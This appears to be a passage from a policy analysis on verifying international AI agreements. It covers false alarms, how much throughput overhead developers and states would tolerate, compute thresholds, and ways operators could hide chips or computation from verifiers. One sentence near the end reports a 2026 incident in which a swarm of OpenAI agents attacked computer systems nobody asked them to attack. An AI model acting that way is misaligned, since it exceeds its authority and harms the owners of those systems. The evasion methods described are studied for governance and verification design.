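A false alarm can be expensive even if the operator is later cleared. If an unexplained reading led the verifier to demand a two-week shutdown of the hypothetical $1 billion data centre, the owner would lose about $19 million in revenue, more than the $15 million it would lose in a year from a 3% slowdown.

If violations are rare, most alerts will be false even when the checks are fairly accurate. Suppose a state breaks the rules in 1% of inspection periods, and the checks catch 90% of violations but also raise an alert in 5% of honest periods. About 15% of the alerts would then be genuine. A government that treated every alert as proof of cheating would usually be wrong, but the checks would be useless to it if it ignored them all.

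*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a verifier respond to a suspicious site in stages. It would first ask for an explanation, then investigate the site more closely. If doubts remained, it could request more intrusive access or a temporary shutdown. An innocent state might therefore have to choose between revealing its code and looking guilty. American officials wrongly took Iraq's refusals in such a situation as a sign of guilt.

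Ambiguous evidence also helped prevent a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. In early 1963, Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three visits a year and the United States asked for seven. Four more visits would have cost either country very little money, but each would have been an opportunity to spy. The governments had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

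Domestic opponents can use such uncertainty to demand stricter verification. A state could muffle a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. American opponents of a test ban assumed conditions that made muffling easy and argued that any remaining chance of cheating was unacceptable. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to muffle a test in secret. Measurements could narrow the disagreement, but politicians still had to decide how much risk to accept. Daley expects the same argument over limits on AI training, where each demand for greater certainty would require more access and revive the fear of spying.

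A permanent commission of experts from both sides could settle many false alarms before they became public accusations. Daley also recommends testing the equipment together before negotiating positions become fixed, so that both governments know how often it gives a false alarm. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear test monitoring, but it took two decades. Because AI changes much faster, Daley suggests short rounds of testing that could begin with unofficial exercises.

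## What level of overhead could AI verification carry before evasion or defection pays?

AI developers and states would probably accept losing up to about 3% of throughput to verification. They might accept 10% if their rivals lost the same, and would need an unusually strong reason to accept more. Nobody has tested these limits. They are inferences from what people say they would accept, what developers have done, and how much delay a slowdown would cause.

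### What people say they would accept

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* predicts that political and commercial acceptance will depend on verification costing "below 10%, ideally below 1%" of the monitored hardware, but offers no data for either number. It also says that paying huge costs would be sensible if that prevented a catastrophe, so the 10% limit is a guess about what people would accept, not about what verification is worth.

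It matters here too what the percentages are measured against. If the whole $1 billion cost of the data centre in the earlier example went on monitored hardware, 10% of it would be $100 million, or $20 million a year over five years. Losing 4% of throughput would cost the same. The 1% target is equivalent to losing 0.4% of throughput.

Developers have mostly described their limits in days. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model (the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text) by at least six weeks. It also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build a better one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended waiting 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) attributes the difference between the two waits to investors and competition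 with other companies.

Anthropic made these changes for safety rather than verification, but they give some idea of how much time a leading developer will give up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the company has often sacrificed revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. The commentator Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, writes that Amodei calls the new steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

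Anthropic has also accepted a form of verification in which outside evaluators now work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes this as the key step for making promises to slow down verifiable. The arrangement barely reduces throughput, but it exposes a great many secrets.

No government seems to have said what percentage of overhead it would tolerate. In September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A government with that attitude might tolerate checks that slow its companies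 only slightly, but probably not much more.

Some researchers would accept far greater losses. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a ban on large training runs. They concede that the ban would sacrifice useful AI and the American lead, and would hurt industry and financial markets. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies these losses, but acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist.

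Technical studies often don't address this question. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which surveys ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, explicitly doesn't assess legal, commercial or sovereignty frictions.

### Turning lost throughput into lost time

A developer can make up for slower chips by waiting for better algorithms. Effective compute counts both chips and algorithms, so halving the computing an algorithm needs is equivalent to doubling the chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single scale of capability and estimates that the computing needed to train a model of a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

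Suppose effective compute grows by a factor G each year, and verification takes a share x of throughput. The developer catches up with where it would have been after t years, when (1 − x) × G^t = 1. That gives

t = −ln(1 − x) / ln G

With G = 6 and x = 10%, t is 0.059 years, or about three weeks. The table also shows a slower and a faster rate of progress:

| Throughput lost | G = 2 | G = 6 | G = 24 |
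|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 16 days | 6 days | 3–4 days |
| 10% | 8 weeks | 3 weeks | 12 days |
| 35% | 7–8 months | 3 months | 7 weeks |
| 50% | 1 year | 4–5 months | 11 weeks |
| 99.9% (a thousandfold slowdown) | 10 years | Nearly 4 years | About 2 years |

The sixfold figure covers algorithms alone. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If a developer's computing power grew fourfold a year along with its spending, G would be 6 × 4 = 24. The estimate for algorithms is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' results ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, and a second method gave a central figure of ninefold. If neither algorithms nor chips improved, the developer would never catch up.

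When progress is faster, a given overhead causes a shorter delay, but each day of delay matters more. A 30-day delay is equivalent to losing 14% of throughput when G is 6 and 23% when G is 24.

The same conversion makes Anthropic's delays comparable with overheads. With G at 6, a 14-day delay equals a loss of about 7%, six weeks about 19%, and the recommended 60 to 90 days about 26 to 36%. These are upper limits, because the company doesn't stop work while it waits. Parekh notes that the company can still use a new model for safety and security research during the 14 days, and its staff can keep using older models to improve the next one.

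All these figures assume that the developer can't buy more computing to replace the lost throughput. If it can, the overhead raises its spending instead of delaying its work. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You, or close to $40 billion a year. At that rate, making up a 3% loss would cost about $1.2 billion a year, a 10% loss $4.4 billion and a 35% loss $21.5 billion. One developer might get the extra chips by outbidding another. But if every developer lost 10% at once, they couldn't all replace it until manufacturers produced more chips.

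The formula also treats the loss as a single setback, but slower chips may slow research as well. If a 10% loss of throughput meant fewer experiments and 5% slower progress, the developer would fall another 18 days behind each year, on top of the initial three weeks. This effect may be growing, because AI now helps with the research and needs chips to run. The Straits Times reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

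Another estimate provides a rough check on the formula. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies shift computing away from research that makes AI more capable, which takes 66% of a company's computing in the paper's example. In a post on the same proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that capping this research at 15% of computing would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. With G at 6, the formula gives ten months for a cut from 66% to 15%. The agreement is encouraging, but both numbers rest on guesses about how progress depends on computing.

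### Who loses the time

A 10% overhead doesn't change rivals' relative position if they all bear it equally, but if only one bears it, its lead shrinks by those three weeks.

According to Parekh, Amodei thinks the gap between American developers is usually a few months at most, and that their lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. A 10% overhead on one American company would use up almost a quarter of a three-month lead over its nearest competitor. The same overhead on every American company would use up about an eighth of a six-month lead over China, and a 35% overhead would use up half. A company that bears the overhead alone therefore has more reason to object than a country does, and a national rule removes much of that reason by also covering the company's domestic competitors.

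A country that goes first may also lose less than these figures imply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese companies too, since the Chinese companies would have weaker models to imitate and less advanced algorithms to steal. Scher and colleagues are less optimistic about acting alone, estimating that if America paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up after only about six months.

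Competition can also cancel the benefit of lower verification overhead. In *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, Trager describes developers who find safer ways to reach each level of performance, then use much of the gain to push performance further. They could avoid this if each could verify that the others were also holding back. Without that assurance, a developer that cut its verification overhead from 10% to 3% might still resent the remaining 3%.

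An operator's finances also limit how much overhead it can bear. The data centre in the earlier example earns $500 million a year, of which $100 million is profit. If that profit already accounts for the construction cost, spread over five years, a 20% loss of throughput eliminates it, and no investor would build another centre like it. An existing centre would keep running for longer, because its owner can't recover the construction cost by closing it. It costs $200 million a year to run, so its revenue would exceed its running costs until it had lost 60% of its throughput.

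A rule could therefore impose a 30% overhead without closing any data centres and still send new investment to countries without the rule. If every country adopted it, computing would become scarcer and more expensive, so customers would bear part of the cost.

### Computers outside the regime

Verification slows only the chips the verifier knows about. A state that hides 5% of its chips from a regime with a 10% overhead avoids losing 0.5% of its total throughput. Hardly any government would risk exposure for that. So at ordinary overheads, the overhead is more likely to make a state leave the regime than cheat.

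The temptation to cheat comes from what the hidden chips can do. Suppose an agreement stops the development of more capable models, but a secret project keeps 5% of a country's chips and continues to improve its algorithms sixfold a year. It would have as much effective compute as the whole country had at the start after

ln 20 / ln 6 = 1.7 years

With 1% of the chips it would take 2.6 years. A small secret team would probably make slower progress. If its algorithms improved only twofold a year, the team would need more than four years with 5% of the chips. In either case the reward for cheating grows while the overhead stays the same, so a level of checking that deters evasion in the first year may not deter it in the third.

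If verification slowed declared chips enough, a state could get as much work from a small hidden share of its chips as from all the declared ones. With a tenfold slowdown, it would need to hide 9% of its chips. With a thousandfold slowdown, it would need to hide only 0.1%.

A state can do undeclared computing without a secret building. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre shows that it has too few unexplained chip-hours left to break the rules. The verifier has to estimate how much work each chip could have done. If it assumes that chips achieve 40% of their theoretical speed, but the operator has secretly reached 50%, the declared work accounts for only four fifths of what the chips did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that an operator might also condense a job to use fewer chip-hours while the chips' power use and other physical signs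 look the same.

An operator could hide computation in the overhead itself. If a verifier expects its checks to slow the chips by 10%, and the operator's engineers reduce the loss to 3%, the operator has 7% of normal throughput that the verifier doesn't expect. Regulators should therefore measure the overhead again whenever the software improves.

Dean and Larsen think audits of a company's computing records could be accurate to within about 6%, even if the company tried to mislead the auditor. Their main worries include computing that the company uses elsewhere and research that it puts in the wrong category. If the 6% is a share of all the company's computing, a company with a 15% cap on capabilities research could really be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows.

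### Do compute thresholds invite avoidance?

Several rules apply only to AI models whose training took more than a set number of computing operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25. A US executive order required developers to report on models above 10^26, but President Trump revoked it in 2025. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, also uses 10^26.

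Thresholds exempt most developers from checks. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that thresholds keep the burden on industry low because only a few companies can carry out the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year.

They also give developers a reason to stay below the line. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to get a highly capable model without crossing it, which it takes from Pistillo and Villalobos:

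- fine-tune a smaller existing model
- reuse parts of existing models
- expand an existing model instead of training a large one from scratch
- let the finished model do more computing for each answer

The last of these requires no extra training. *Beyond Training* suggests that a capability that would normally take 10^26 training operations might take only 10^24 if the model could reason for longer or try many answers. Both the European threshold and the former American one exclude computing used after training.

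A developer that crossed a threshold and denied it would be hard to catch. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing rule comes with an independent technical way to confirm how much computing a developer used.

There is little evidence so far that developers avoid the thresholds on purpose. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report by 机器之心, adds that many had taken far fewer. A company trying to escape a rule would be more likely to stop just below the threshold, as Spanish firms did with tax monitoring. Better algorithms are a simpler explanation for the low totals. A proper test would be to check whether models cluster just under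 each threshold, but developers seldom publish the necessary figures.

The disclosure is still a problem for thresholds. backslashN (2026) worries in *backslashN's Shortform* that it undermines agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored ones may soon be dangerous. A reply points out that McCandlish said "most" models, so the most powerful ones may have used more. Even if that is right, the worry remains, because with algorithms improving sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about 15 months.

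A fixed compute threshold covers more and more models. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) counted about 20 above the European threshold in early 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast 165 by the end of 2028, with 81 above 10^26, and warned of excessive burdens on developers and strain on regulators. Leading models may now need less computing than outsiders assumed, so the forecast could be too high. The European Commission can raise its threshold to spare more developers or lower it to catch more of the models that efficient training has made dangerous, but it can't do both with one number.

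Limits based on a model's abilities would avoid some of this trouble. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any further training. A more efficient algorithm wouldn't help a developer stay under such a limit. But Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Developers could respond by shifting effort to that stage.

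A strict enough threshold leaves little room for avoidance. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 operations, monitor it above 10^22, and allow no more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about five years to reach 10^24. But the rule would cover thousands of universities and small companies that have never been inspected.

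### Four bands of overhead

The following bands are inferences from the evidence on AI and other technologies. The percentages are shares of throughput lost on declared machines, assuming that equipment and staff cost little by comparison.

**With an overhead of up to about 3%**, a developer would lose less than a week. One country could probably impose this alone if a licence or an important customer depended on it, and if the checks protected the developer's secrets. Well-tuned confidential computing already stays within this range for inference, as did the software defences that spread widely. The best reason for doubt is the slow spread of DNSSEC, which takes little computing power but also gives domain owners little benefit. Developers would likewise need a reason to accept verification, even at a low overhead.

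An overhead of **3 to 10%** means a delay of up to three weeks. Compliance could hold if close competitors carried the same overhead and could confirm that the others did. Many computer users kept the processor fixes of 2018 even where they lost more than 10% of performance, and Anthropic's 14-day wait falls within this range even at its upper limit. But the processor fixes protected the people whose computers they slowed, and they arrived automatically. A data centre that sells its throughput would lose half its profit at 10%, and its owner would have time to lobby before the rule took effect.

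**An overhead above 10%, up to about half,** would mean a delay of three weeks to almost five months. To accept that, governments would need a shared fear of disaster, good evidence that rivals were complying, and some way to keep investors building data centres. Anthropic's six-week delay, worth up to 19%, shows that a leading company will sometimes give up this much by choice, but it did so once and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. It chose 14 days, rather than the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends, for the rule that would apply to every new frontier model. The history of American audits is also discouraging, since Congress and regulators kept exempting companies from a check that cost most of them well under 1% of revenue.

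No past inspection regime seems to have slowed its members' main activity **severalfold**. Verifiers could still use methods this slow on small random samples, which would bring the overhead across the whole fleet down to one of the lower bands. States might also accept them for an activity they have already agreed to stop or nearly stop, because speed would then matter little. The clearest example is Scher and colleagues' proposed ban. If states wanted to keep using AI at full scale, a tenfold slowdown would reward anyone who could hide a tenth of their chips.

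At any of these levels, a state could refuse verification that exposed military secrets or produced too many false alarms. The bands describe only how much speed a state would likely give up if those problems were under control.

### What could raise the limits

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a country's willingness to accept intrusive checks may depend on how much it distrusts other countries and fears advanced AI. Fear should make it accept more intrusive checks. Distrust has mixed effects, because a government that distrusts its rivals wants to inspect them but is reluctant to let them inspect it.

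An accident can increase the fear. Amodei wants to slow down partly because in 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and partly because AI has begun to speed up its own development. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's first essay. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that the company calling for restraint is the one winning the race.

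Nobody was hurt in that incident, and the response was modest. Anthropic let in outside evaluators and later accepted some delays, while the US government settled for a voluntary accord. Lifland and colleagues report that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies have asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI. A disaster that killed people would probably raise the limits on acceptable overhead much further, but governments might then demand checks that engineers hadn't finished testing.

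Subsidies can offset the financial cost of verification but not the delay. A government could pay a developer with Anthropic's budget $4.4 billion a year to cover a 10% overhead, but the developer would still be three weeks behind if it couldn't get more chips. Giving it priority for new chips would help more, but this only works for one favoured company or country, since the chips have to come from someone else's order.

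Access to chips can also serve as a reward. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that only participants should get the latest generation. The neoclouds' acceptance of NVIDIA's tracking suggests that companies will accept a lot to keep their supply. Exclusion could set back a state without comparable chips of its own far more than a 10% overhead would. With chips a tenth as efficient, it would be 15 months behind at G = 6. The threat of exclusion is weaker against China, which is building its own chip industry and has already restricted imports of American chips.

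Gradual introduction would let companies tune their software before the rules became strict. Tuning can cut the loss from over 30% to about 1%, as it did in tests of confidential computing. Larsen and Dean similarly argue for starting with voluntary audits, because regulators could write workable rules faster if companies had already tested the process. Scher and colleagues also propose building up their agreement in stages. But algorithms keep improving during the phase-in. If the phase-in takes 15 months, each chip still outside the regime will be able to do what ten could do at the start.
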